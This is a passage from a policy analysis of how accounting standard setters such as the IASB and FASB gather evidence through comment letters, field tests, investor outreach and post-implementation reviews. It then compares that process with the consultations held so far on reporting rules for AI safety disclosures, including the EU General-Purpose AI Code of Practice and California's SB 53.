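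Boards also anticipate opposition. Members and staff talk to companies while they write a draft, and they can guess which proposals companies will oppose. If they soften a requirement in advance, companies don't need to ask for the change, so the data include neither a request nor a success. The group with the most influence over a draft may therefore object to it the least. Shields found that regulators opposed the IASB's proposals less than any other major group, and suggests that they may have raised their concerns earlier.

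The success rate of a respondent's comment letters can also understate its influence. Teixeira De Freitas suggests that accounting firms may have settled many points with the IASB before the draft on consolidation appeared, so their letters mainly raised points the board had already refused. Such a firm would have few of its written requests accepted despite having considerable influence. Respondents can also bargain by asking for more than they expect to get, which lowers their success rate without reducing their influence.

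Some lobbying bypasses the consultation, so a study of comment letters alone would miss it. During the 2008 crisis, European leaders and finance ministers demanded that banks be allowed to retrospectively stop measuring some financial instruments at fair value, so that falls in market prices would no longer reduce their reported results. The IASB gave in, outside its normal due process. In the years that followed, the financial industry's letters failed more often than other groups' letters, but this concession was probably worth more to many banks than any change they obtained by letter.

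Comment letters seem least effective against views a board already holds firmly. In Mattli and Büthe's survey of finance executives, more than 92% expected the IASB to move to full fair value accounting, and more than 76% thought it should not. Over a decade of letters on financial instruments, the board changed many of the details but kept its preference for fair value.

### Many letters and much influence

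These studies give little evidence that a group can get the changes it wants by sending more letters. No group's requests succeeded consistently more often than the others', and the accounting firms had the least success on IFRS 7 even though their letters were much more detailed than most. After publishing a draft, a board appears willing to clarify it, less willing to change it fundamentally, and occasionally willing to start again.

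But groups with equal success rates can still have unequal influence, because some make more requests than others. On IFRS 7, users' requests succeeded slightly more often than any other group's, but users made only 11 requests, all from a single respondent. They therefore account for six of the 211 accepted requests, or about 3%. A board can judge each request purely on its merits and still produce a standard that mostly reflects the concerns of those who write in.

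Suppose that five AI developers each make 40 requests about a draft rule on safety reports, and ten outside groups each make four. These figures are invented. If the standard setter accepts 44% of the requests from both sides, as the IASB did on IFRS 7, the developers obtain 88 changes and the outside groups about 18. Many of the 88 may be sensible clarifications. Others may each remove a small part of the disclosure for a good reason, until readers of the final report learn much less than they would have under the draft rule.

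Success rates would not reveal this loss, because they leave out readers who were content with the draft and so asked for nothing.

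## Field tests and direct consultation of report users

Boards have two ways to get evidence that comment letters leave out. Companies often guess at how a draft standard would work, so boards can ask them to try it on their own figures before it becomes final. Boards can also ask investors directly what they need.

### How a field test works

The IFRS Foundation counts many activities as fieldwork, including interviews, workshops, case studies and experiments on how people interpret a draft. It expects a board to do some fieldwork for every project except minor amendments, and to weigh the cost against what it is likely to learn. According to Ravlic, the IASB did fieldwork with just eight companies from seven countries for the goodwill consultation that attracted the students' letters.

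The IASB ran a much larger test in 2021, after proposing a new way of writing disclosure rules that March. A standard would explain what investors need to know and why, and each company would judge which information met that need. Most of the items named in the standard would be optional. The draft applied this approach to two existing standards, on fair value and on employee benefits such as pensions. Anyone drafting rules for AI safety reports would have to make the same choice between fixed lists and stated aims.

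The IASB's *Preparer fieldwork* (2022) describes how the staff ran the test:

1. They recruited companies through the board's standing group of preparers, industry associations, national standard setters and a notice on the website. Fifty took part.
2. They asked each company to write the note to its accounts that it would publish under the draft, for one or both standards.
3. Each company filled in a questionnaire about how it chose what to disclose, who was involved, what its auditors would want to see and what the new approach would cost.
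4. The staff met the companies to discuss the results.
5. They summarised the findings in papers for a public board meeting in February 2022, and published the questionnaire too.

Many companies did everything the staff asked, but some sent a template without numbers, generally because a complete note would have cost too much to prepare. Others sent no note because they expected to change very little.

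According to the IASB's *Preparer fieldwork results* (2022), most companies liked having an explanation of what investors wanted, but they were divided over making most of the items optional. Many of the British companies supported the idea and most of the German ones opposed it. The opponents mainly feared that auditors and regulators would treat the optional items as a checklist, forcing companies to disclose each item or justify leaving it out. Almost all the banks and other financial companies expected reports to become harder to compare, because some companies would disclose as little as possible and others would disclose everything on the list.

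The fear about auditors was mostly a prediction, since only a few companies had managed to involve their auditors in the trial. Some of those had no trouble, a few disagreed with their auditor about whether a note met the stated aim, and a few found that their auditor preferred a fixed list. Testing the checklist problem would have required far more auditors. The companies' starting point also affected the results. Some had matched their existing notes to the new aims and looked for gaps, and many of these said they might have written different notes if they had started from scratch.

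A few companies, mostly in Europe, intended to make the improvements they had found without waiting for the board to finish. The board later decided not to amend the two standards, although it kept the idea of explaining investors' needs in future disclosure rules. The fieldwork was only part of the reason for that decision, since the board also had the comment letters by then.

### When analysts read the trial accounts

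FASB and the IASB ran a joint test in 2009 that also asked users what they thought of the results. The boards had proposed a new layout for the main financial statements in an October 2008 discussion paper. The new layout would have separated a company's business from its financing, broken large totals into smaller items and required the direct method for cash flows, which shows the cash received from customers and paid to suppliers. Companies would have sorted items into categories by how their managers ran the business, which the boards called the management approach.

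Thirty-one companies, 12 of them American, reworked two years of accounts into the new format, according to the IASB and FASB's *Field test summary* (2009). The boards told them not to change their computer systems and allowed estimates and shortcuts. Twenty-eight of the companies then completed a 32-question survey.

The trial accounts showed problems that the boards could have missed in letters. The 27 companies whose accounts the staff compared had added a total of 1,050 lines, an increase of 49%. Many of the new lines contained little information. A company that sold several kinds of product might split its cost of goods into "materials", "labour" and "overheads", but each of these was still a total for the whole group, and the staff doubted that it would help anyone predict future cash flows. The new categories also separated little, since over 90% of the amounts fell into the operating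 category. The staff could count the lines and amounts themselves, so these findings do not depend on whether the companies liked the proposal.

For the users' side, 105 people registered, and 43 completed a survey about the old and new versions of one set of accounts. The IASB and FASB's *Analyst Field Test Results* (2009) compares their answers with the companies':

| | Companies | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
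| New format shows core operations better than the old one | 46% | 84% |
| New format shows financing better | 25% | About half |
| Breaking totals into smaller items | 54% said it went too far | 82% found it useful |
| Direct method for cash flows | 57% called it the least useful feature | 65% found it useful |
| Management approach | Ranked most useful | Ranked least useful |

The analysts who read the trial accounts valued the extra detail and cared least for the feature that gave managers the most freedom. If the boards had relied only on the companies' evidence, they would have concluded that the new format mostly added clutter.

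The test was still weak, because only five equity or credit analysts read figures from real companies. Regulation FD, an SEC rule, stops listed companies from giving significant information to selected investors before everyone else, so the staff could not show analysts the companies' trial accounts. Instead, they merged the accounts of two steel companies into one disguised set, which 18 people read, 11 of them academics. The other 25 read invented examples from the discussion paper. Companies' identities would be even harder to disguise in a field test of an AI disclosure, where readers could probably recognise any of the few developers.

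The staff warned that the 43 participants had chosen to take part and did not represent analysts in general. Participants also did not have to calculate or decide anything, so the survey recorded their opinion of the new format's usefulness without testing it. When the staff asked why the management approach would help, two-thirds of the explanations either relied on things the discussion paper did not support or concerned another part of the proposal. A better test would give one group the old report and another the new one, ask both the same questions, and compare the accuracy of their answers.

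The staff changed the model, partly because of what the companies had told them. They then asked the original companies whether the changes addressed their concerns and reduced the cost, according to an IASB paper on the follow-up. The staff also tested the revised draft with 15 companies and met 42 investors or other users, according to IAS Plus' *Financial statement presentation*. But the joint project did not produce the standard that investors wanted. CFA Institute (2021), a professional association of investment analysts and managers, told FASB that the work was still incomplete and asked again for the direct method.

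### Volunteers and their costs

Companies choose whether to join a field test, and most of those that do are large. Some smaller companies told the IASB that they had stayed out of the 2021 test because the two standards hardly affected them or because they outsourced the work. A field test may therefore understate the cost for small companies, which have fewer people to make the judgements a new rule requires.

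Overstated costs are also likely, because a company that dislikes a draft has a good reason to volunteer and report a high cost, and the board cannot inspect its accounts department to check. However, the 2021 answers do not look like coordinated exaggeration. Some companies expected no significant extra cost, many expected costs that would fall after the first year, and some expected lasting costs. Large groups, particularly banks, said the cost would be high because they would have to collect every possible item from their subsidiaries before they could judge which ones mattered.

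A board can ask another bank whether such an explanation is true, but it can do much less with a bare total. The board should also separate what a company did in the trial from what it predicts. The 31 companies in the joint test showed that they could produce rough versions of the new statements using estimates and existing systems, but they could only forecast the cost of producing accurate ones every quarter.

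CFA Institute complained in 2021 that FASB stressed what a new standard would cost companies and neglected what investors lose without one. It wanted FASB to state the level of technology it expects companies to have, so that a company with outdated software could not use its own costs to block a rule for everyone. It also suggested surveying investors about the costs a new standard would save them. Companies had called the direct method of reporting cash flows prohibitively expensive, and CFA Institute asked FASB to check whether this was still true given better technology.

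Having users read the trial reports helps with only half of this problem. It gives the board evidence of benefits to weigh against the companies' costs, but an investor can't tell whether a note took ten hours to write or a thousand. To check that, a board would need time records from the trial or an outside accountant who knows the systems. The 2021 test left contact with users to the companies, and only some companies showed users their notes. A board that wants evidence from users has to recruit them itself, as the IASB did in 2024 when it tested digital tags for a new standard and held debriefing meetings with both preparers and users.

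### Asking companies first and investors later

The order in which a board consults people can matter as much as what it asks them. In September 2017, FASB took on a project about segments, the parts of a business for which a company reports separate results. Investors had long complained that companies could hide a weak business behind a strong one by combining their segments.

FASB's *Segment Reporting Website Project Page Tentative Board Decisions Reached to Date* (2022) lists what followed:

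- In 2018 a first study tested two ways to limit the merging of segments. After discussing the feedback, the board told its staff to concentrate on disclosures instead.
- In 2019 a second study examined whether companies could report more about each segment, such as its research spending, inventory and cash flow.
- In 2020 the staff took some of the possible disclosures to investors. The board then settled on a narrower idea, under which a company would report the significant expenses of each segment that its chief decision maker already saw regularly.

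FASB had publicly invited listed companies to join the second study and asked them whether the possible changes would work in practice, as The Accountant reported. The list of decisions does not give the number of companies in either study, so an outsider cannot judge from it how much evidence lay behind the board's change of direction.

According to EY (2024), the final 2023 standard added the expense disclosures but did not change the rules on how companies identify and combine segments. Two years later, CFA Institute (2025) still listed segments among investors' priorities because FASB had not addressed those rules. The companies may have had good practical reasons to oppose the first two proposals. But the board had already set aside the question of changing those rules when the staff began their 2020 outreach, so investors mostly helped to choose among the remaining disclosures.

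### What the IASB must do to hear from investors

The IFRS Foundation's handbook acknowledges that investors and analysts can be under-represented among letter writers, and the letter counts and surveys support this. It therefore says that the boards take additional steps to consult investors and analysts throughout a project, which can include surveys, webcasts, private meetings and meetings with representative groups. The staff summarise what they hear in papers for the public board meetings, where the board considers it alongside the letters.

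The board also has to report to the DPOC on how it has consulted investors, during the project and in the review at the end. It must be satisfied that it has enough information from investors to make an informed decision. The handbook sets no minimum number of investors and does not specify which of the steps a board must use, so the board itself judges whether it has done enough.

Standing groups save the staff from finding new people for every project. The Capital Markets Advisory Committee gives the IASB the views of investors and analysts, and the ISSB has its own Investor Advisory Group. The foundation normally advertises for group members. Most meetings are public, with papers and recordings online. If a group meets in private, the foundation posts a summary.

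The staff review each group every year. The IFRS Foundation's *Meeting summary* (2025) records their conclusion that all the active groups were doing their intended job. For the IASB's groups, they based this on surveys of group members, board members and staff, and on discussions with the board. These people know whether the meetings run well, but they are less well placed to judge whether the investors in the groups resemble other investors. The staff could also put a few questions to investors who have never served on a group, which would take little effort.

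### The dispute over FASB's investor committee

In its 2021 letter, CFA Institute asked FASB to re-establish the Investors Technical Advisory Committee, which FASB had formed to get investors' views on current projects. CFA Institute argued that the board had lost sight of investors, its main readers. Of 30 projects completed between March 2019 and July 2021 that affected public companies, 16 improved, clarified or simplified existing standards, six postponed standards and eight ended without action. FASB had made little progress on the three priorities that CFA Institute had named in 2016.

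It wanted the committee to work like the Private Company Council, which represents privately held companies and has advised FASB since 2012. The council can vote to give private companies exceptions to the standards, which take effect if FASB endorses them. A committee of investors with similar standing could have submitted a proposal to the board and obliged it to respond.

The request sounds slightly odd given FASB's own account. FASB (2024) says that the committee has existed since 2007 and is now called the Investor Advisory Committee. It is the board's only advisory group made up entirely of one kind of stakeholder. In 2024 it had 11 members and typically met at least twice a year. But it only advises, and two FASB staff members chair it, whereas the Private Company Council has its own chair, according to Accounting Today's *PCC shares annual report*. FASB thus kept an investor committee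 but did not give it the position that CFA Institute had in mind.

The board relies more on direct contact. Two former investment analysts on its staff run an outreach programme, and in the year to June 2024 the staff had more than 400 "interactions" with investors, almost all of which FASB initiated. *FASB Releases 2025 Investor Outreach Report* (Bramwell, 2025) also gives a total above 400 for the following year. These totals count contacts, so the same analyst may be counted several times. Two board members in 2024 also had long careers in investment research. The Investor Advisory Committee gained four new members in March 2026 (Deloitte, *FASB Appoints New Members of Investor Advisory Committee*, 2026) and met in May to discuss subjects including the financing of data centres.

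Some evidence suggests that the outreach affects decisions. In November 2024, FASB issued a standard requiring public companies to break down their main expenses, and its chair, Richard Jones, said investors had asked for this "time and again" (Sibayan, 2024, *FASB Releases Standard Improving Disclosures on Income Statement Expenses*). When companies pressed for a delay, Jones held to the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026). Yet CFA Institute's 2025 letter describes investors' priorities as essentially unchanged from nine years earlier.

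CFA Institute also has difficulty speaking for investors. For that letter, it invited 24,931 members who work as portfolio managers or analysts to take a survey. Less than 1% responded (212 members), and only 107 of the responses were complete. A committee on the council's model would have given investors more power, but its members would still have had to guess what most other investors thought.

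### Openness and candour

Private outreach gives outsiders much less to check than published letters do. When staff write in a paper that investors wanted a disclosure, a company that disagrees can't ask which investors, and other investors can't object that the sample was unrepresentative. FASB starts nearly all of these conversations, so its staff also choose whom to call. Even if they try to be fair, they could hear mainly from people who already share their views.

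FASB replies that many investment firms do not let their staff speak publicly in the firm's name, and often have no single view. A project can also outlast an investor's interest in a company's shares. FASB therefore reports investors' views in public meetings and documents without naming them. Ravlic makes a similar point about the IASB's goodwill consultation, which included 94 outreach sessions, 30 of them with users. In such sessions a board often gets frank comments from people who would never write a comment letter.

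This reply is mostly convincing for investors, because many of them would say nothing without confidentiality. Their reasons are also nearly as useful without their names. If an analyst explains that a combined figure hides a failing business, the staff can publish the explanation and anyone can test it against real accounts. But if a company privately says that a rule would cost it $20 million, nobody else can check the figure, and the company could have made the claim in a comment letter. Confidentiality is much harder to justify for factual claims like this, except to protect genuine secrets.

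The published summaries would protect the public better if they gave numbers. Even in the 2021 field test, where the IASB defined its terms, "many" could mean either a small majority or a large minority. With 50 companies, the staff could have given exact counts without identifying anyone. They could do the same for investors, say what kind of investor held each view, and let the people they spoke to correct the summary before the board meets.

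## Agenda consultations and post-implementation reviews

Comment letters and field tests both require a draft standard. Before writing one, the board has to decide that the subject deserves a standard. Some years after the standard takes effect, it also has to decide whether the standard worked.

### How a subject reaches the agenda

The IASB must publish a request for information about its work plan at least every five years. In it, the board asks how it should divide its time between developing new standards and maintaining existing ones, how it should choose among possible projects, and which projects matter most. Until 2026, the rule was "every five years". The IFRS Foundation added "at least" so that a board could plan for a shorter period.

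Before the board adds a project, it considers whether companies report a matter badly, how important the matter is to users, which companies and countries it affects, and how widespread or acute the problem is. The board must also expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. It can add urgent projects between consultations, but it must consult its advisory bodies before adding a major project that the last consultation did not consider.

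According to PwC, FASB consults every few years to refresh its agenda after finishing a batch of standards. Its staff first ask people which accounting problems trouble them, then arrange the answers by topic in an invitation to comment.

### FASB's 2025 consultation

FASB published its latest invitation to comment in January 2025 and asked for responses by the end of June. It had received 129 by late August, counting comment letters, outreach meetings and advisory group meetings, according to FASB's *Agenda Consultation* (2025). They covered more than 70 topics. CFO Dive reported that respondents most consistently wanted work on hedge accounting, alternative funding arrangements, and how the consolidation rules interact with other transactions. One board member found the feedback less concentrated than in 2021, when nearly all respondents supported letting companies carry assets such as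 Bitcoin at fair value. The 2021 round led to a standard on crypto assets.

FASB's chair promised that every topic would come back for a vote at a public meeting. In November 2025 the board added a project on the equity method, which a company uses to account for a business it influences but does not control. Preparers had named this a top priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Board Adds Project to Streamline Equity Method of Accounting* (2025), and companies including Eli Lilly and Block had called the method too complicated and costly. The same day, the board rejected a topic on accounting for tax credits, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 12 Meeting* (2025).

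In February 2026 the board agreed a three-stage plan for hedge accounting, which starts with limited repairs and ends with a possible rethink of the whole model (Deloitte, *FASB Holds February 25 Meeting*, 2026). A draft of limited amendments was open for comment by June, about 17 months after the invitation to comment (WICPA, *FASB seeks comment on hedge accounting guidance*, 2026). In June the board also declined projects on earnings per share and several not-for-profit matters. It advised its staff on further research into the cash flow statement but made no decisions (Deloitte, *FASB Holds June 11 Meeting*, 2026).

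A priority of preparers became a project within five months of the comment deadline, while the cash flow statement, which CFA Institute had asked FASB to improve in 2021, was still in research a year after that deadline. These two topics are not enough to show favouritism, because streamlining one method is a much smaller job than redesigning a main financial statement, and a board that wants to complete projects will tend to start with the smaller one. But companies may be better placed than investors to propose small projects, because they know exactly which paragraph of a standard causes them trouble.

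### The IASB's third consultation

The IASB's third agenda consultation opened in March 2021 and ran for 180 days. It drew 124 comment letters and 37 replies to an online survey. The IFRS Foundation's *Third Agenda Consultation* (2022) reports 29 letters from standard setters, 24 from preparers, 22 from accountancy bodies and 16 from users. Users sent 13% of the letters, which is a high share for accounting, and 26 of the 74 outreach events were with users.

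The survey figures are less clear. The foundation's paper reports one user among the 37 replies, but the IASB's *Third Agenda Consultation Feedback Statement* (2022), published two months later, reports seven. Since 22 of the replies came from individuals, the two documents may have classified individual investors differently.

Respondents suggested or commented on about 70 projects. The board estimated that it had room for two large ones, three or four medium-sized ones, or four or five small ones. It shortlisted seven:

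| Project | Rating by respondents | Decision in 2022 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets | High by most | Added | Under way |
| Cash flow statement | High by many; users' top priority | Added | Under way |
| Climate-related risks | High by most | Added as a narrow project | Started by March 2025 |
| Pollutant pricing schemes | High by many | Reserve list | Candidate, not started |
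| Operating segments | High by many users, low by many others | Reserve list | Candidate, not started |
| Cryptocurrencies | High by most | Refused | Candidate, not started |
| Going concern disclosures | High by many | Refused | Not a candidate |

The remaining candidate in 2026 was accounting in economies with very high inflation. Most respondents in 2021 had rated a project on inflation as low priority, so the board evidently does not treat the ratings as votes. But the IASB's *Work Plan* (2026), a staff paper from June, states that the board has no capacity to add a new project.

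### Why the fourth consultation is late

The IASB began preparing its fourth agenda consultation in March 2025 and planned to publish a request for information that October, covering 2027 to 2031. In July the ISSB decided it would like to consult on its own agenda in 2027. The IASB's *Project direction* (2025) recommended waiting for the ISSB, so that people would not face two requests in short succession and could consider both boards' plans together. The IASB agreed unanimously in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Accounting and Sustainability Boards Sync Up Work Plans* (2025). The priorities set in 2022 now stay in force until the joint consultation ends in 2028.

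Whether this satisfies the five-year rule depends on when the five years start. The handbook requires the next consultation to begin within five years of the end of the last one. The third ended with its feedback statement in July 2022, so the staff told the DPOC that the board would comply if work began by July 2027 (IFRS Foundation's *IASB's Fourth Agenda Consultation* (2025)). The foundation's constitution also requires a consultation "every five years from the date of the most recent public agenda consultation". The staff quoted this rule too, but claimed compliance only with the handbook. The two requests for information will be about six years apart.

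The DPOC's members supported delaying the agenda consultation, and the reasons for the delay are sensible, but an editorial in World Accounting Report noted that it might hold up one or two projects. The decision on the pollutant pricing project was delayed twice. IPE's *IASB delays decision on pollutant pricing mechanisms project* reported that the board had left the decision to the next agenda consultation, and the board then postponed the consultation.

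### Influence that leaves no draft

When a board rejects a topic, it publishes no exposure draft, so researchers have nothing to compare with a final standard, as Bamber and McMeeking did. A company that kept a subject off the agenda would therefore not appear in the studies of influence, although it might have gained more than any company that got a paragraph of a draft changed.

The written reasons help only a little. In 2022 the IASB explained separately why it had rejected projects on cryptocurrencies and going concern disclosures. It gave one collective set of reasons for the 60 or so topics that were not shortlisted. Some did not seem important to users, some might not involve a deficiency in reporting, and some might cost more than they were worth. Someone who had proposed one of these topics could not tell which reason applied to it. FASB's promise of a separate public vote on each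 topic is better.

Who draws up the list of possible projects also matters a great deal. The IASB's request for information described 22 possible projects, and no more than a few respondents suggested any topic not on the list. For the fourth consultation, the staff planned to discuss the list with eight advisory and other groups before the public saw it, according to the IASB's *Proposed approach* (2025). Only one of the eight, the Capital Markets Advisory Committee, represents investors and analysts.

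Respondents can also slow a board down without opposing any particular rule. In 2021 many respondents asked the IASB to spend less time on new standards, partly because companies needed a period of relative calm. The board reduced that time slightly and noted that many of the same respondents had proposed more projects than it could undertake.

Users disagreed with everyone else most clearly about operating segments, and the board put that project on its reserve list. This fits the idea that preparers can delay a project, but the board put pollutant pricing on the same list even though it had wider support. The board also ruled out in advance any change to the rule that lets companies define segments as their managers see them, so users who wanted that rule changed would not get that change even if the project started.

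Projects already under way are better protected from withdrawal. In 2025 the IASB's staff proposed not to ask respondents whether the board should withdraw active projects. The staff wanted to stop respondents from calling a project a low priority merely because they disliked its direction.

The IASB declined to take on a cryptocurrency project because it thought one might be premature when the assets were part of a "new and rapidly evolving ecosystem". This reason is especially relevant to AI, because a frontier developer could make the same argument against almost any disclosure, often sincerely. FASB wrote a standard for some of the same assets. Respondents told it in 2025 that several accounting problems with crypto assets remained, but investors had a standard to rely on in the meantime.

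### What a review asks

The IASB must carry out a post-implementation review of every new standard and major amendment. Under the 2026 handbook, a standard is working as intended if two things are true:

- the benefits to users are not significantly lower than the board expected;
- the costs of applying, auditing and enforcing it are not significantly greater than the board expected.

In a post-implementation review, the board judges a standard against its stated objective and the effects analysis the board published when it issued the standard. It also considers how markets have changed since then and whether the standard has had unforeseen consequences.

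Under earlier rules, a post-implementation review began after a standard had been applied for two years. In 2024 the DPOC proposed that a review should instead begin once there was enough information. Many respondents objected that this was too uncertain, and some thought late reviews would be less effective. The final rule keeps this principle but expects a review to begin within five years of the standard's effective date. A board that wants to start later must tell the DPOC why and when it expects to start.

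A review has two phases. In the first, the board asks investors, preparers, auditors, regulators and national standard setters what it should examine, then publishes a request for information with its own initial assessment. In the second, it considers the responses along with academic research and other evidence, and decides whether to amend the standard, refer a question to its interpretations committee, publish guidance or do nothing. The IFRS Foundation stresses that a review is not a standard-setting project and need not lead to one.

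Some respondents to the DPOC suspected that the boards wanted to look only for fatal flaws. The DPOC denied this and removed wording that might have suggested it. But it kept the word "significantly" in both parts of the test, which leaves a board considerable discretion.

### The leases standard after seven years

Since January 2019, IFRS 16 has required companies to report most leases on the balance sheet, including many that the previous standard left off. A company that rents shops or aircraft now reports the right to use them as an asset and the future payments as a debt.

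The IASB began its review in June 2024, five years and five months after the standard took effect. Under the 2026 rules, it would have had to explain the delay. It took public comments from June to October 2025 and reached its conclusions in July 2026.

The review is unusually useful for checking forecasts because the staff compared the board's expectations with what people reported. The table summarizes the comparison in the IASB's *Ongoing costs for lessees of applying the measurement requirements in IFRS 16* (2026).

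| Subject | What the IASB had expected | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing costs in general | Only marginally higher than before | High, and according to many significantly higher than the board expected |
| Recalculating the debt when a lease changes | Rarely onerous | More frequent than expected, often by hand at smaller companies |
| Choosing an interest rate to value the payments | An extra cost, with savings elsewhere | A major cost that the savings did not offset |
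| Exemptions for short and low-value leases | Substantial relief | Less relief than expected |
| Deciding how long a lease lasts | No high cost | Costly, according to some |

The staff accepted that the ongoing costs were higher than the board had expected, but they did not accept every complaint. They pointed out that respondents had not explained why determining the length of leases cost more than it had under the old standard, which already required companies to know their lease terms.

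The IASB's *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026) reports a familiar division in opinions of the standard as a whole. Most accounting firms and standard setters and many users were positive, while many preparers were negative. Supporters said that investors could now see how much companies really owed. Critics mostly argued that leases, or some of them, are not a form of borrowing, which is an argument against the standard itself rather than evidence of how it has worked. A few wanted to return to the old standard.

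Two credit-rating agencies disagreed about whether companies were avoiding the rule. One saw signs that more leases had variable payments, which can keep a debt off the balance sheet. The other saw much less manipulation than under the old standard. Only people who read many companies' accounts could have supplied this evidence, and a review based mainly on preparers' comments would have missed it.

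All 12 board members agreed that IFRS 16 was "overall working as intended", according to the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases*. They also agreed to research ways of cutting the cost of applying the standard, such as fewer recalculations and a simpler interest rate, and to clarify how a company should account for rent that a landlord forgives. They took no action on most other matters. The review has produced no amendment so far, and the IASB (2026) has yet to decide when the follow-up project will start.

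FASB reviewed its own leases standard and published its report in November 2025. According to the IASB's staff, the review found that lessees' ongoing costs were significantly higher than FASB had expected, mainly because companies' systems often could not handle the leases that had moved onto the balance sheet. FASB described the overrun in stronger terms than the IASB's staff used, but did less in response. Its staff identified nothing that needed immediate change, and the board will monitor the costs.

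### Findings that wait for the next agenda

A board can also pass a finding to its next agenda consultation. In March 2025 the IASB's staff drew up a tentative list of 15 possible projects for the fourth consultation, and nine of them came from earlier reviews. Several came from the review of IFRS 15, the revenue standard. They included projects on how to account for a company's payments to its customers and on when a company that arranges a sale for someone else should report the whole price as its own revenue.

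Because the board postponed the consultation, these topics must wait until 2028. The leases review added another by referring to the same consultation a question about the sale and leaseback of a single asset, such as a building, held in its own company. A problem can therefore be acknowledged in a full public review and still have to compete again for the board's attention.

### Do reviews correct the forecasts?

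The leases reviews showed that both boards' forecasts had underestimated the cost. The boards had developed their leases standards together over many years, so this is one mistake rather than two, but it is still a warning against assuming that companies always exaggerate costs.

In a review, the board doesn't go back to the predictions in individual comment letters. If one company had warned that a standard would cost it $20 million a year and another had predicted $2 million, the board would not ask either what it actually spent, so companies can overstate costs with little risk that anyone will remember. To change this, a standard setter would have to ask for predicted costs in a fixed format, record what each figure covered, and ask the same companies the same questions after they had applied the rule.

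The evidence on leases was weaker. The published comparison contains hardly any figures. It sets a forecast that costs would be "marginally higher" against many respondents' later statements that they were "significantly higher". As in a field test, the companies had chosen to take part and had a reason to stress their costs. Leaseurope's *Ten Years On, How Is IFRS 16 Looking?* (2026) argued that the cost of adopting the standard was probably disproportionate for leased equipment and vehicles. This may well be right, but Leaseurope represents the leasing industry.

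Benefits are even harder to check. Many preparers doubted that anyone used the new information, because investors rarely asked them about leases. But investors may have stopped asking because the accounts now included the information they needed.

### A board reviewing its own standard

The same board writes the standard, forecasts its effects, chooses the review questions and announces the result. The Due Process Oversight Committee (DPOC) checks only the procedure. These are good reasons to distrust a finding of "working as intended".

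The leases reviews suggest that the distrust should have limits. Both boards reported that they had misjudged costs, which an organisation intent on defending its work would be unlikely to do. The IASB also published the comparison. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting, held its own consultation, and most of its respondents also thought the standard broadly worked but cost a lot. In addition, ten years after a standard appears, most board members are probably judging their predecessors' work.

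The boards' findings seem more trustworthy than their decisions about how to respond. An outside body could gather the evidence and publish it before the board responds. This would matter more for AI safety reports, because a new standard setter would have no record of admitting mistakes, and its critics would include both developers and people who thought it had been too lenient with them.

### Five years and a few months

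AI developers replace their leading models within months. A developer that did so every six months would have released 15 generations from when companies began to apply IFRS 16 to the end of the IASB's review. FASB's limited fixes to hedge accounting were quick by the field's standards, but the developer would still have released nearly three generations between the invitation and the draft.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because a reporting rule can outlast the models it covers. A requirement to name the tests a developer ran, and who ran them, could stay useful for a decade, while a requirement to report the score on a particular test could be pointless after one release, once every new model gets full marks. An AI standard setter could therefore keep its general requirements unchanged for some years and revise its list of tests much more often. The DPOC points out that accounting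 boards already deal with practical questions without waiting for a review, and sometimes amend a standard before it has taken effect.

Faster reviews might also have enough evidence. The IFRS Foundation wants its boards to wait for data on trends and for academic research, which take years to accumulate when companies report once a year. Five developers that each released two models a year would produce 20 safety reports in two years. A small staff could read them all in full and quickly see whether they were comparable and whether developers had found ways round a requirement. Two years might still be too short to learn whether the reports had helped anyone prevent a serious accident, if such accidents are rare.

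## How AI reporting rules have been consulted on so far

Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write reporting rules without a standard setter like FASB. Some consulted the public first, while others published a finished text. How closely each process resembles accounting due process depends on who drafted the rule, who could comment, how long the comment period lasted, whether the comments were published, and whether the drafters gave reasons in reply.

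| | Who drafted it | Who could comment | For how long | Comments published | Reasons in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | 13 independent experts | Nearly 1,000 registered participants | 14, 27 and 19 days on three drafts | No | General explanations with each draft |
| US Commerce Department reporting rule, 2024 (never adopted) | The department | Anyone | 30 days | Yes | Due with the final rule, which never came |
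| California's SB 53, 2025 | A state senator, with advocacy groups as sponsors | Anyone | About nine weeks | Names of supporters and opponents | None required |
| White House accord, 2026 | Agreed between the White House and six companies | No public step | None | None | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No public step announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

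### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models, but leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code can more easily show that they comply with the law. Under the code's safety chapter, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before release, covering the risks, tests and safeguards. The code is therefore already a standard for AI safety reports, although the public may see only a summary of each one.

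The AI Office ran the process and appointed 13 independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups and draft the code. An opening consultation in summer 2024 drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants then registered, including developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025.

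The three comment periods totalled 60 days, half of what the IASB normally allows for a single exposure draft, and the second ran over Christmas and New Year. That is hard on a charity with one person working on AI. But with three rounds, someone who had objected to the first draft could see whether anything had changed in the second, and object again if it had not. Respondents to the IASB seldom get this opportunity, because most of its projects have only one exposure draft.

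The last stage of consultation was weaker. The Commission published no further draft in the more than three months between the deadline for comments on the third draft and the final code, so most participants first saw the last round of changes when they could no longer affect them.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving model providers privileged access. The providers had attended separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants joined large online meetings where they had much less chance to speak. When the Commission launched the process, it said it was holding the workshops because the code was mainly addressed to providers, and that minutes would be available to all participants.

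This is a reasonable defence of such meetings, since the IASB also meets companies separately when it tests a draft. But the IASB meets a small sample of the thousands of companies that will apply a standard, whereas the few developers who met the drafters repeatedly in Brussels together made most of the models that the safety chapter would cover. Minutes make up for this difference only if they record who asked for which change.

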